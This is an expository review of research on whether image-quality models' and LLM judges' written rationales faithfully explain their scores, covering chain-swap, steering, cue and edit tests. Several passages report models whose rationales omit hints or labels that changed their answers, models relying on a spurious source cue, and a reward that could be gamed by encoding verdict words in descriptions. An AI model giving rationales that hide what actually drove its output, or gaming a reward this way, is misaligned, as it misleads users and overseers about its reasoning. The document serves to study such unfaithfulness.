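Li and Nishida had a model write about each picture, then gave the same model only the text and asked for a score. They tested their reproduction of Q-Insight and three versions with further training. They rewarded the first version, which they call chain-of-thought, for writing text from which it could recover the human score without the picture. They trained the second, self-consistency, to predict the score both with the picture and from its text alone. The third, which resembles an autoencoder, received the picture and the human score, wrote an explanation, and then had to recover the score from the explanation. The table gives rank correlations with human scores.

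| Model | KonIQ, with the picture | KonIQ, text only | Average of six datasets, with the picture | Average of six datasets, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-Insight (reproduction) | 0.907 | 0.827 | 0.790 | 0.714 |
| Chain-of-thought | 0.907 | 0.819 | 0.790 | 0.712 |
| Self-consistency | 0.905 | 0.879 | 0.789 | 0.762 |
| Autoencoder-like | 0.912 | 0.861 | 0.791 | 0.725 |

Q-Insight's text evidently contains much of the information needed to rank the pictures. The shortfall may be due partly to missing information and partly to the unfamiliar task, since Q-Insight was not trained to score without a picture. Self-consistency training closed about two thirds of the gap on KonIQ, a collection of ordinary photographs with the usual flaws. It worked best when Li and Nishida updated the model only on the pass that included the picture. That would fit a model that learned to write text from which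 scores are easy to recover, rather than one that learned to read text better.

These figures compare each set of scores with people's ratings, and an explanation of the model's score needs a comparison of the two sets with each other. If two sets of scores have rank correlations r₁ and r₂ with the same human ratings, their correlation with each other can be as low as

r₁r₂ − √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))

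For the self-consistency model on KonIQ, the accuracy figures of 0.905 and 0.879 give a lower limit of 0.59. The real figure is probably much higher, because the same model produced both sets and is likely to repeat its mistakes. But a small gap in accuracy doesn't guarantee that the score a particular photographer received can be recovered from the text.

### Verdicts in place of reasons

A text can be enough to determine a score without giving any reason for it. For example, "This is a good photograph" is enough if the model has learned to turn "good" into a score of 4.

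This is a danger for a training method from Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding Perception-Reasoning Closer to Human in Blind Image Quality Assessment*. Their model receives a picture and writes a description, some reasoning and a rating. It then receives only its own description and has to rate the picture again. The reward for the second rating is

r = 0.5 (1 + cos(πx/t)) if x < t, and 0 otherwise

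where x is the distance between the rating and the MOS, and t is a threshold of at most 1. With t at 0.5, an error of 0.1 earns 0.90 and an error of 0.25 earns 0.5. Li, Yu and their co-authors propose that a model which can predict quality from its own description has learned to reason consistently. Adding the reward raised the average rank correlation from descriptions alone from 0.724 to 0.757 on six datasets. It also raised the correlation with the picture available, from 0.789 to 0.831, so the method is useful for scoring.

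The model could earn much of this reward by encoding the score in the description, without mentioning focus or light. Suppose it puts the correct one of Q-Align's five rating words into every description. On the second pass it converts the word to the midpoint of its interval, so its score is off by at most 0.4 on a scale from 1 to 5. If the human scores are evenly spread and t is 0.5, the average reward is 0.62 with five rating words and 0.88 with ten.

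Li, Yu and colleagues tried to prevent this by telling the model to describe only visible content. Some of the trained model's published texts still contain judgments, such as that the quality of a picture of pink flowers "seems satisfactory". The examples don't separate the description from the reasoning, so that remark may not have been in the part the model used for its second rating.

Li and Nishida tested for the problem by deleting "good", "moderate", "average", "poor", "decent" and similar words before the model scored the text. The self-consistency model's average fell only from 0.762 to 0.760, and they conclude that it does not rely on such superficial cues. The result also illustrates why attention is misleading, because this model attended strongly to words such as "good", "moderate" and "average" when scoring from text, but deleting them made hardly any difference.

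However, a text can still reveal the verdict after the listed words are deleted. "Satisfactory", "pleasing" and "no distracting flaws" can convey the same judgement, and a description containing only praise implies a high score even if it uses no word on the list. A stricter test would have another model rewrite each text to keep the observations and drop the evaluations. This might be feasible for compression artefacts but would be harder for aesthetics, because a phrase like "harmonious colours" is both an observation and a verdict.

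### Giving a model another picture's chain

Even genuine written reasons may have no effect on the score. A contradiction between the reasons and the score is an obvious warning sign. *Building Reasonable Inference for Vision-Language Models in Blind Image Quality Assessment* (2025) reports models that call an image clear and then rate its quality as poor. But agreement doesn't prove that the reasons influenced the score, since the model could have produced both separately from the image.

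Li, Zhu and colleagues tested for influence by changing the chain. They used Qwen2.5-VL, a family of multimodal language models, in versions with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters (7B and 32B). They compared the original "base" models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, using either a reward for accurate scores, as in Q-Insight, or a reward for correct rankings, as in VisualQuality-R1. In each test the model received the usual picture and prompt, followed by a chain that the researchers had altered, and then wrote its answer. They altered the chains in three ways:

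- They swapped in the chain that the same model had written about a different, randomly chosen picture.
- They replaced the chain with meaningless filler of the same length.
- They shuffled the chain's own words into random order.

The table shows results on KADID-10k, a dataset of artificially distorted pictures. The trained models were trained on other pictures from the same dataset. All columns except the last give the rank correlation with people's ratings of the picture the model received. The last column gives the correlation with people's ratings of the picture the swapped chain was about.

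| Model | Own chain | Filler | Shuffled words | Swapped chain | Swapped chain, compared with the other picture's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base 7B | 0.601 | 0.651 | 0.620 | 0.053 | 0.598 |
| Base 32B | 0.576 | 0.593 | 0.589 | −0.038 | 0.584 |
| Score-trained 7B | 0.893 | 0.893 | 0.892 | 0.809 | 0.355 |
| Rank-trained 7B | 0.931 | 0.930 | 0.930 | 0.920 | 0.108 |
| Score-trained 32B | 0.819 | 0.806 | 0.813 | 0.393 | 0.667 |

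Given a swapped chain, written for another picture, the base 7B model produced scores that were almost unrelated to the picture it was shown. They matched the other picture's ratings about as well (0.598) as its ordinary scores match the right ones (0.601). The swap barely affected the rank-trained 7B model, with a drop from 0.931 to 0.920. The effect on the score-trained 32B model was in between, but its scores followed the swapped chain more closely than the picture.

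The pattern also holds on KonIQ-10k, where the base 7B model fell from 0.761 to 0.078, while the version rank-trained on that dataset fell only from 0.921 to 0.917.

### Why filler does no harm

Giving the base model a chain written for a different picture ruins its scores, but giving it meaningless filler does no damage. This is probably because the model can base its score on either the chain or the picture, and gives priority to the chain when it contains an assessment. Filler contains no assessment, so the model would use the picture, whereas a swapped chain would lead it to follow an assessment of the wrong picture.

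For example, suppose people rate a photograph 4.2, the swapped chain describes one they rate 1.8, and the model's score is a weighted average of the ratings implied by the chain and the picture. With a weight of 0.9 on the chain, the score is 0.9 × 1.8 + 0.1 × 4.2 = 2.04. With a weight of 0.05, it is 4.08. If the model's own chain and the picture both imply 4.2, the weights make no difference, and with filler all the weight shifts to the picture. The model therefore outputs about 4.2 with its own chain or with filler, whichever source it normally weights more.

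Occlusion maps had the same difficulty with the two lamps in the street scene. Removing a chain tests whether the model can score accurately without it, and all five of these models could. Swapping the chain tests whether its content can influence the score. The photographer who reads "the horizon tilts" next to her 5.9 wants to know whether that reason influenced her score, so the swap is the more relevant test for her.

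Shuffling is harder to interpret because a shuffled chain still contains words like "blurry", "noise" or "excellent", which a model could use in any order. The base 7B model may have scored well with shuffled chains because it used these words, or because it treated the text as meaningless and relied on the picture. The results in the table fit both explanations.

The chain still had some influence on the rank-trained model's scores. After the swap, 74.3% of them moved towards the other picture's quality, compared with 70.7% for the base 7B model. Part of this movement may be chance. A score that happens to be high on one attempt will tend to be lower on the next, and a randomly chosen picture will usually be worse than a highly scored one, so a high score would tend to move towards the other picture's quality even if the chain had no influence. Whatever the cause, the movements were too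 small to change the order of the pictures much.

### Exchanging chains between models

A swapped chain may also be too obviously wrong. If the picture shows a lighthouse and the chain describes a dog's fur, a model might discount that chain even though it normally uses the chains it writes itself. The rank-trained model's small drop would then be weak evidence of how it ordinarily scores.

Another experiment in *Of Chains and Gains* helps address this objection. Li, Zhu and colleagues had each trained model score pictures using the chains its base model had written about the same pictures, and had the base model score them using the trained model's chains. Each chain describes the picture being scored, which avoids the mismatch. The results are again rank correlations on KADID-10k.

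| Which model scores, and whose chain it receives | 7B, score-trained | 7B, rank-trained | 32B, score-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, base model's chain | 0.601 | 0.601 | 0.576 |
| Base model, trained model's chain | 0.876 | 0.861 | 0.792 |
| Trained model, base model's chain | 0.879 | 0.909 | 0.659 |
| Trained model, trained model's chain | 0.893 | 0.931 | 0.819 |

The base 7B model follows its chains closely and reaches only 0.601 with them. If the trained 7B models depended on the chain as much, the base model's chains should have pulled them down towards that figure. They still reached 0.879 and 0.909 with those chains, so mismatched chains alone do not explain their weak dependence. The trained 32B model fell from 0.819 to 0.659, so its score does depend on the quality of its chain.

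The second row shows that training also produced better chains. The base 7B model improved from 0.601 to 0.876 with the score-trained model's chains, without any change to its own weights.

Li, Zhu and colleagues hypothesized that the improvement could come through the chain, bypass it, or come from both paths. They conclude that both paths improved. Shapley's rule can roughly divide the improvement between the chain and the scorer. For the score-trained 7B model, the total improvement is 0.893 − 0.601 = 0.292. Adding the better chain first gains 0.275 and adding it last gains 0.014, so its share is the average of the two, about 0.14. The better scorer's share is about 0.15. At 32B, the shares are 0.19 for the chain and 0.06 for the scorer.

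At 7B, either change alone produces nearly the whole improvement, so the two are close substitutes. The equal division does not show this, as with light and composition.

### How chains can improve while their influence shrinks

A chain can be useful without influencing the score. One can measure how useful its content is by giving the chain to a model that follows chains, as the base model does. The chain's influence depends on how the scoring model uses it. An experienced examiner may write better notes than a beginner and also need them less when deciding on the mark. Similarly, a model that gets better at detecting distortions can write about them more accurately and also use what it detects directly in the score.

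The rewards do not prevent this, because they depend only on the score. There may even be pressure towards using the picture directly, because that would make the score steadier. Language models choose words partly at random, so a model writes a different chain each time, and a score that follows the chain varies too.

Training improved the scores partly by making them steadier. Li, Zhu and colleagues had each model score every picture 512 times. Averaging the base model's scores for each picture raised its rank correlation, closing part of the gap to a single score from a trained model. On unfamiliar datasets, the averaged scores often matched or beat the single score. On the dataset used for training, a large gap remained, which they attribute to the trained model's better mapping from pictures to scores. These results give reason to suspect, but don't show, that the randomness of the chains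 caused the weaker dependence.

The reason the 32B model stayed more dependent on its chain is less clear. Li, Zhu and their co-authors note that its chains had moved furthest from what its base model would write, and suggest that dependence on the chain may grow with that distance. The chain experiments included only one trained 32B model, so the difference could also be specific to that model or its training.

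### Steering the chain's internal representation

In a last experiment on the chain, Li, Zhu and colleagues kept the text fixed and changed the model's internal activations. For each layer, they trained a linear predictor of the MOS on the activations at the chain's last token. They then shifted those activations along the predictor's direction, enough to change its prediction by up to one point on the 1-to-5 scale, and let the model output a score. As a control, they made a shift of the same size in an unrelated direction.

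Training had made quality easier to predict from these activations at every layer. But the shifts changed the rank correlation by at most 0.005, no more than the control did. The researchers conclude that the activations contain information about quality that the score doesn't depend on.

That distinction is sound, and other work supports its first half. *Lost in Read-out* (2026) fitted similar predictors to three vision-language models and could recover quality from almost everywhere in their internal states. In two of the models, the rank correlation on KonIQ fell only from about 0.90 in the vision layers to between 0.84 and 0.89 in the last language layer. If information about quality is present nearly everywhere, finding it in the chain is little evidence that the model uses it there.

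The steering experiment has a weakness as a test of whether scores depend on the written reasons, because rank correlation can't detect a shift that raises every score by the same amount. The share of scores that move in the intended direction, which Li, Zhu and colleagues also measure, is better suited to this test.

The other weakness is that steering had no effect on the base models either, although the swaps had already shown that their scores follow the chain closely. The steering test therefore can't show that the trained models' scores are independent of their chains. The score can draw on every token in the chain, so shifting only the last one may leave most of the relevant information in place.

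### Beyond one family of models and technical quality

All the models in *Of Chains and Gains* belong to the Qwen2.5-VL family, and the datasets for its chain experiments concern technical quality. A network can detect blur and noise from the pixels without describing them. The chain could matter more for judging whether a visual joke works, if that takes more steps, or less for judging beauty, if that depends on too much to fit into a short text. The swap test needs only pictures, chains and human scores, so researchers could run it on AVA or AADB without deciding which reasons are correct.

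Evidence from other tasks suggests that this kind of training often, but not always, weakens dependence on the chain. Yu and her co-authors trained a small language model on 40 kinds of text problem, rewarding only correct answers. The causal importance of the chain fell on 19 of them, and its sufficiency fell on 17. Where both ended up low, training the model to answer without a chain worked about as well. Both measures reliably rose where training raised accuracy by more than 50 percentage points, presumably on problems where the model had to learn to work through the steps.

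*Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) studies a more subjective judgement, whether an image is persuasive. It tests whether decisions change when someone alters the visual evidence that the rationale relies on. Averaged over four models, this sensitivity was 75.1% before additional training, 59.2% after reinforcement learning that rewarded only the answer, and 65.7% after training on written rationales. After the rationale training, the rationales were consistent with the decisions 99.1% of the time. The test changes the picture and not the text, so it doesn't separate the picture's direct effect on the decision from its effect through the rationale. It is still another case in which rationales match the decisions better than they explain them.

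The swaps also test only how a model uses a chain when it scores. Writing chains during training could still have improved the model, even if it no longer needs them. In support of this, Zhao and colleagues found that a model they trained by reinforcement learning without chains reached an average rank correlation of 0.744 on seven datasets, compared with 0.783 for Q-Insight.

But that version of Q-Insight had also learned to name distortions. If the model without chains had no second task, the fair comparison is with the version of Q-Insight trained only to score, which reached 0.739. In that case, the advantage came from the second task, not from writing reasons.

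### Rewarding the reasons separately

If rewards for scores don't make a model use its reasons, developers can reward the reasons as well. Yu and her co-authors added their two measures, the causal importance and the sufficiency of the chains, to the reward for correct answers. This raised both measures, and the answers were as accurate as before. A version for scores would have to deal with verdict words, since a reason such as "excellent, so a high score" could do well on both measures.

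*MR-IQA-2* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) instead rewards the model for stating faults that are real. The model writes its reasons and then a rating. An image editor changes the picture to address the reasons, for example by removing noise they mention, and a separate model scores the picture before and after. The rise in that score is the reward for the reasons, and the rating has a separate reward for agreeing with people. Each reward affects only the corresponding part of the output, so a rating that is right by luck no longer reinforces false reasons.

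Edits based on the trained model's reasons raised the separate model's scores by 0.789 on average, compared with 0.213 for Q-Insight's reasons. Edits based on the untrained model's reasons lowered the scores by 0.137. The trained model's advantage was smaller when Q-Insight did the scoring, at 0.561 against 0.138. Some of the gain could come from advice that improves almost any picture, such as "increase the sharpness". Giving the editor reasons written about a different picture would show how much of the gain comes from such advice.

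This is probably the most useful of the rewards for a photographer who wants to improve her picture, because it favours reasons that lead to a better one. But it doesn't make the rating depend on those reasons. Li, Lin and their co-authors describe their method as preserving the causal relation from reasoning to rating. The reasons do come first in the output, but they also came first in the rank-trained 7B model whose score hardly changed when it received another picture's chain.

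## Testing for unstated influences and failed predictions

To swap a model's chain of thought, a researcher has to insert text into the model's output, which some commercial services don't allow. Two other tests only require changing the input. In a cue test, the researcher adds something that should not affect the score, then checks whether the score changes and whether the rationale mentions the addition. Suppose a photograph scores 5.9 without a caption and 6.8 with a caption about a national prize. If the rationale for the 6.8 praises the light but doesn't mention the prize, it leaves out something that added 0.9 points. In an edit test, the researcher changes a feature that the rationale cites and checks whether the score changes as the rationale implies.

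### Hints that go unmentioned

Miles Turpin and colleagues made cue tests well known with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions and asked for reasoning before the answer. In some prompts, the correct option in every worked example was "(A)". In others, the user suggested a wrong answer. Accuracy fell by up to 36 percentage points on 13 reasoning tasks, and the models wrote plausible arguments for the wrong answers. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported an answer favoured by the cue, and only one mentioned the cue.

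In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on models trained to write long chains of thought. They counted only cases in which a hint changed the model's answer to the hinted one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

A hint's effect on multiple-choice questions is easy to see because the answer switches. A score can change from 5.9 to 6.0 by chance if the model writes a different chain of thought each time, so testing whether a hint affects scores requires averaging over several runs or many items.

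### Labels on equally good summaries

In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested five small LLM judges that compare two summaries of a document, choose the better one or declare a tie, and explain the verdict. In the main experiments, the same language model wrote both summaries, which differed only in wording. Two people checked 100 pairs; one called 94 of them ties and the other called 92 ties.

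Each judge compared 1,000 pairs of summaries under several conditions. One condition had no labels, and another had labels attributing summary 1 to a language model and summary 2 to an older program that extracts sentences. The researchers call these the true labels, although a language model had written both summaries. They also tried swapped labels, and placebo labels that looked credible but carried no information. The table shows how many times out of 1,000 each judge, given a plain prompt, preferred summary 1.

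| Judge | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels | Placebo labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 | 960 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 470 | 860 | 760 | 680 |
| Mistral-7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 460 | 750 | 750 | 230 |
| Zephyr-7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 920 |

Without labels, the judges split their choices almost evenly and never declared a tie, even though the prompt allowed one. With labels, three of the judges preferred summary 1 every time. Even the placebo labels had large effects, and they pushed Qwen2.5-7B towards summary 2.

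The results with swapped labels are harder to interpret. If the judges favoured whichever summary carried the language model's label, swapping the labels should have moved their preference to summary 2, but all five still preferred summary 1. Tapwal and colleagues say in one place that the judges followed the misleading labels and in another that they barely moved towards them. The shifts they report for this condition also don't match their own counts. The experiment therefore shows that labels can change these judges' verdicts, but not that the judges consistently favour a particular label.

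In a separate check, the two summaries were identical and only the labels differed. Each of the five judges declared a tie in at least 97.6% of these comparisons. Labels may therefore affect a verdict only when the summaries' wording differs, though the prompt may also have encouraged ties.

### Measuring changes in the explanations

Tapwal and colleagues also measured whether labels changed the explanations when the verdict stayed the same. They turned each explanation into an embedding and calculated the distance between the versions with and without labels,

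δ = (1 − cos)/2

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings. Identical explanations have a distance of 0. The reported values were between about 0.75 and 0.81 for all five judges, which the researchers describe as substantial rewriting. As average distances, these values are implausible. A distance of 0.75 requires a cosine of −0.5, and even unrelated texts rarely have a cosine that far below zero. The researchers also define a second measure, the share of explanations that changed by more than a set threshold, and the values would make more sense as shares.

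Their other measure checks whether an explanation leans towards the label. It is 1 if the explanation's embedding is closer to a description of the side the label favours, 0 if it is closer to a description of the other side, and 0.5 if they are equally close. Mistral-7B had the highest average, about 0.43, and Llama-3.1-8B was between 0.25 and 0.35. But explanations unrelated to the labels would average 0.5 if they were equally likely to be closer to either description. To know whether 0.43 is high, one would need the same measurement on explanations written without labels.

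Neither measure records whether the explanation gives the label as a reason, which is the main question in a cue test. The second could even penalise honesty, because an explanation that reads "I preferred summary 1 because a language model wrote it" would probably count as leaning towards the label, while one that cited better flow would not.

### Fixing the evidence before the verdict

As a remedy, Tapwal and colleagues propose a procedure called Proof-Before-Preference. The judge first writes notes on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, and quotes supporting passages. It can't change the notes afterwards. It then gives each summary 0 to 5 points per criterion, using only the notes, and adds up the points to reach a verdict.

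With this procedure, the judges declared ties in 82% to 94% of comparisons, with or without labels, and divided the rest almost evenly. When the researchers showed swapped labels first and then the true ones, the judges changed their verdicts in 5% to 22% of cases, compared with 76% to 85% with the plain prompt. Some of those changes may have been a reaction to being asked again, which the researchers could have tested by repeating the request without new labels.

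Just asking the judge to consider the four criteria did not have this effect. Judges given such a prompt declared ties in 71% to 84% of comparisons without labels but in only 8% to 22% with the true labels, and verdicts for summary 1 made up most of the difference. A list of criteria seems to have given the labels more ways to affect the verdict.

Ties were the right answer for most of these pairs, so the remedy improved the verdicts. But a judge that declared every pair a tie would be perfectly stable, and these experiments don't show whether the procedure still detects real differences in quality. The notes might also be biased, because the judge sees the labels while writing them. If a label makes the judge look harder for faults in summary 2, keeping the notes fixed preserves that bias. Hiding the labels until the notes were finished would be safer.

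Tapwal and colleagues also padded one summary with redundant text. This moved 4% to 11% of verdicts towards the padded summary with the plain prompt, and 9% to 14% with the list of criteria. Padding makes a summary less concise, and conciseness was one of the criteria, so a good judge's verdicts should have moved away from the padded summary.

### A source description that predicted quality

Labels can affect an existing judge, but a model can also learn to use a cue during training. Li and colleagues, who ran the chain swaps in *Of Chains and Gains*, trained image-quality models on KADID-10k with a line of text added to each prompt. In one version, they wrote in this line that the picture came from a good-quality or bad-quality source. The statement matched the human rating for about 90% of the training pictures, with "good" for highly rated pictures and "bad" for poorly rated ones. For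 a control model, they shuffled the same statements at random among the pictures. They rewarded both models for accurate scores, as in Q-Insight.

Other models learned with different cues: an unverified preliminary rating of 4.50 or 1.50, the letter A or B, or a neutral sentence that appeared either eight times or once. The table gives the rank correlation between model scores and human ratings for the models whose cue predicted the rating in training. The last column shows how much higher the same pictures scored, on average, with the cue version paired with high ratings than with the other version.

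| Cue | Cue matches the ratings | Cue reversed | Cue removed | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter A or B | 0.843 | 0.799 | 0.821 | 0.11 |
| Good or bad source | 0.881 | −0.027 | 0.781 | 1.36 |
| Preliminary rating | 0.878 | −0.011 | 0.760 | 1.37 |
| Repeated sentence | 0.891 | 0.594 | 0.827 | 0.59 |

The control models stayed between 0.814 and 0.825 in every condition. Reversing the source description, so that good pictures came with "bad", lowered the other model's figure from 0.881 to −0.027, which means its scores had almost no relation to quality. The repeated sentence also had a sizeable effect, though it contained no information about the picture.

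To separate use of the cue from better judgement of pictures, Li and colleagues calculate

I = (ρ_cue,matching − ρ_control,matching) − (ρ_cue,reversed − ρ_control,reversed)

where ρ is the rank correlation. A model that had become better at judging pictures would keep its lead over the control when the cue was reversed, so I would be about zero. For the source description, the lead was 0.881 − 0.823 = 0.058 when the cue matched and −0.027 − 0.819 = −0.846 when it was reversed, so I is about 0.90.

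An ordinary benchmark would miss this problem if its test pictures carried the same cue as the training pictures. It would rank the model that relied on the source description above the control, even though that model was worse at judging the pictures themselves. Without the cue, the model reached 0.781, compared with 0.821 for the control.

The original model already responded to some cues. Changing the preliminary rating from 1.50 to 4.50 raised its scores by 0.82 on average. Training with shuffled cues cut that effect to less than 0.01, so shuffling could be a practical remedy when developers know which cue to worry about.

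All of these models wrote a chain before the score, but the analysis covers only the scores, not whether the chains mentioned the cue. A chain that reads "The source is described as bad, so I give this 2.1" would reveal the problem to any reader, while one that blamed heavy noise would give a false account of the same score. Both chains would earn the same accuracy reward. Counting mentions of the cue in the chains would be a simple addition to the experiment and would show whether a photographer could have noticed the shortcut by reading the reasons.

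### Why stability under cues is not faithfulness

A judge can ignore every cue and still give false reasons. The program described earlier, which grades essays by word count and gets its comments from a separate language model, is an example. If that model sees only the essay, a label such as "written by a professor" changes neither the score nor the comment. The program passes any test that uses labels, even though its comments don't give the real reason for the grade. Only a test that varied the essay's length would reveal this, and a researcher would first have to think of length.

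The formal definition of faithfulness in Tapwal and colleagues has a similar gap. They call an explanation e of a verdict r faithful if

Pr(r | X, e) = Pr(r | X)

where X stands for the relevant features of the texts. The equation means that someone who already knows X learns nothing further about the verdict from the explanation. But a sentence about the weather also meets this condition. So does every explanation from a judge whose verdict follows entirely from X. The researchers don't try to check the equation directly, and they use stability under cues as a practical substitute.

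They describe that stability as necessary but not sufficient for reliable explanations. A fair verdict does require it, but an explanation can be faithful without it. If a judge takes half a point off an essay because of a label and writes "I took off half a point because of the label," the deduction is unfair but the explanation is accurate. A cue test should therefore check the score and the rationale separately and report both results.

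The result is clearest when the cue changes the score but the rationale doesn't mention it, because the rationale is then incomplete for that item. If the score doesn't change, the test has found no influence to explain. A rationale that does mention the cue may still be inaccurate, since a model might write "this picture won a prize" about every prizewinner, including those whose scores the prize didn't affect.

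### A predicted and an observed change

An edit test changes something described as relevant in the rationale, rather than adding something irrelevant. The edit is based on the rationale, whereas a counterfactual search looks for any edit that reaches a given score.

The photographer's picture received a score of 5.9 and the rationale "The colours work well together, but the horizon tilts." She asks the model how much the tilt lowered the score, and its answer is 0.4 points. This predicts that the picture would score 6.3 with a level horizon.

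She rotates the picture by three degrees to level the horizon and crops the blank corners, which also removes a strip along each edge. The crop might change the score by itself, so she makes a control version with the same amount cropped and no rotation. She has the model score each version 16 times and averages the results.

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original | 5.9 |
| Cropped only | 6.1 |
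| Rotated and cropped | 6.0 |

The levelled picture scores 0.1 higher than the original, but the crop alone added 0.2, so the rotation changed the score by 6.0 − 6.1 = −0.1. The rationale predicted a change of +0.4. If single scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.2, each average of 16 scores has a standard error of 0.2/√16 = 0.05, and the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 0.07. The result is consistent with the tilt having no effect, but not with it lowering the score by 0.4.

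The photographer may still want to level the horizon, because the remark could be right about the picture's merits even though it doesn't help explain the 5.9. If the score had risen as predicted, she would know that the tilt affected this picture's score, but not whether the written remark played any part in producing that score or what else the rationale left out.

Most rationales don't give a number, so researchers usually test only the direction of the change. This test is weaker because a guess has about an even chance of being right.

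### Rationales that fit the decision better than they predict it

*Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* reports a direction test of this kind on a large scale. The models judged whether a picture was persuasive for a message such as "Make coffee at home" and gave reasons. GPT-5 turned each rationale into an instruction to weaken the evidence it cited, and an image editor carried out the instruction. The researchers then compared the probability of the original decision before and after the edit,

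Δ = log P(decision | original picture) − log P(decision | edited picture)

and counted the decision as sensitive to the cited evidence if Δ was above zero. They also had GPT-5 judge whether each decision followed from its rationale, which they call consistency.

Training on written rationales raised average consistency from 90.3% to 99.1% but did not raise sensitivity. The gain in consistency is unsurprising, because larger models had written those rationales to fit a known answer.

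| Model | Sensitivity before training | Sensitivity after training on rationales |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 82.1% | 70.0% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 75.4% | 66.5% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 63.4% | 69.3% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 79.5% | 57.2% |

The average fell by about nine points, though it rose for Gemma. The researchers suggest that the training rationales list many details of a picture, so the models learn to cite some that matter little to their decisions. This is plausible, because the share of rationales that matched the picture also rose after training, from 61.5% to 79.3%.

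The fall in sensitivity looks smaller when compared with the results of control edits, which were visible changes that the researchers meant to leave a picture's persuasiveness alone. These lowered the probability of the decision about half the time, so 50% sensitivity is close to what any edit would produce. The control rates also fell after the training. Subtracting them from the sensitivity figures leaves the cited evidence with an average advantage of about 21 points before training and 19 points after. By this measure, the training had little effect on how well the rationales predicted the models' behaviour.

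The edits were also imperfect. People compared the original and edited pictures, and in 74.9% of the cases with a majority view, the majority thought the edit had shifted persuasiveness in the intended direction. The image editor is therefore probably responsible for some failures of sensitivity. Because the models chose between "persuasive" and "unpersuasive", the results don't show whether a rationale can predict how much a score will change.

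### What a consistency check misses

Consistency is much easier to check than sensitivity, because a program needs only the text and the verdict. Such checks can find contradictions, as when one model in the persuasion study gave several reasons why a picture was persuasive and then answered "No".

However, a high rate of consistency is weak evidence that the reasons mattered. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which LLM judges decided whether answers to medical and scientific questions met particular criteria, and wrote a critique either before or after the verdict. A larger model then checked whether the critique supported the verdict. Critiques written after the verdict, which could not have influenced it, passed more often in seven of eight settings.

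The check passed critiques more often when the judge wrote them after the verdict, even though those critiques can't have influenced the verdict. This makes sense, since the judge could see the verdict and write a critique to match.

The researchers recommend putting the verdict first for other reasons. Chatbots trained on verdicts given before the critique had the best average performance in 12 of 16 comparisons. The researchers suggest that when a weaker judge writes its critique first, an inaccurate critique may mislead the judge. If so, a critique written first does affect the verdict, as a faithful explanation must, but its mistakes carry over. A developer who only needs accurate verdicts may reasonably prefer to have them first, but the consistency check is not a good reason for someone who needs to know why a verdict was reached to choose that order.

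The check is also less informative for scores than for yes-or-no verdicts, because a critique that passes may still fit most of the scores on the scale. "The answer omits the dose" supports the verdict that a criterion about dosage is not met, but "the light is good and the composition a little crowded" could support a 6, a 7 or an 8. Zhang and colleagues found lower consistency for ratings from 0 to 10 than for true-or-false verdicts in seven of eight settings.

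### True reasons that fail to predict the outcome

A stated reason can be true even when a prediction based on it fails. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) shows this using decisions for which the exact rule is known. In one example, a family applying for public housing in the United States has assets above the limit and also owns a suitable home. Either fact is enough for a denial. A language model given the rules and the application explains that the assets are too high. This is true, but if the family brings its assets under the limit and applies again, it will still be denied because it owns the home.

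The study examines whether any change to the facts an explanation cites could reverse the decision. Each independent reason for the denial is a set of facts that together force it. For such a change to exist, the explanation must cite at least one fact from every set. In the housing case, the sets are {assets} and {home}, so the explanation must cite both. If the sets were {income, age} and {income, residence}, citing income alone would be enough, provided a change in income could undo both reasons.

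Arunkumar tested 20 language models on seven sets of rules, some for software permissions and some for US benefits. When a denial had a single reason, citing a true reason was a good sign that acting on the explanation could work. For smaller models, this sign had a 93% chance of ranking a random explanation that could work above one that could not. When a denial had several reasons, the chance was 49%, no better than guessing. For 37% of the explanations that stated at least one reason in full, no change to the cited facts alone would have reversed the denial.

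When another language model, GPT-6 Luna, rated whether the reasons in the explanations were correct, its ratings did little to identify the explanations that could work (62%). It identified them much better when it rated whether changing the cited facts would get the request approved (97%). A check on a scoring model's rationale could similarly ask what an edit would do to the score, not only whether the remarks are true.

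These explanations describe an external set of rules that the model can read, not the model's own computation, so the study doesn't measure how faithfully a model explains its own scores. It is useful for edit tests because the rules are known exactly, so we can be sure that a reason was true even when fixing the stated problem changed nothing.

A scoring network could behave in the same way. Suppose it caps the score of any picture with a serious distraction, and the photographer's picture has two, a tilted horizon and a bright litter bin. Levelling the horizon or removing the bin alone leaves the score at 5.9, but doing both raises it to 6.6. Someone who tested only one edit at a time would wrongly dismiss both remarks.

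The photographer's earlier result therefore rules out a 0.4 gain from correcting the tilt alone, but the tilt could still lower the score once another fault is fixed. To find out, she would have to test combinations of edits, which means scoring four versions of the picture for two reasons and 32 for five. A researcher can save effort by starting with the version that fixes every fault listed in the rationale. If that version scores no higher than a control with equally large but irrelevant edits, those faults probably don't explain the low score. If it scores higher, undoing one edit at a time shows which edits the improvement depends on.

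Such tests are more useful when explanations list every reason. In Arunkumar's experiments, asking for every rule that caused the denial raised the share of explanations that could work by 14 to 61 percentage points for the 14 models with the most room to improve. The explanations also became longer, and most of the smaller models cited more facts that had nothing to do with the denial. A longer list of reasons for a photograph's score would also be more likely to include the real influences, but the photographer would have to test more edits to identify them.
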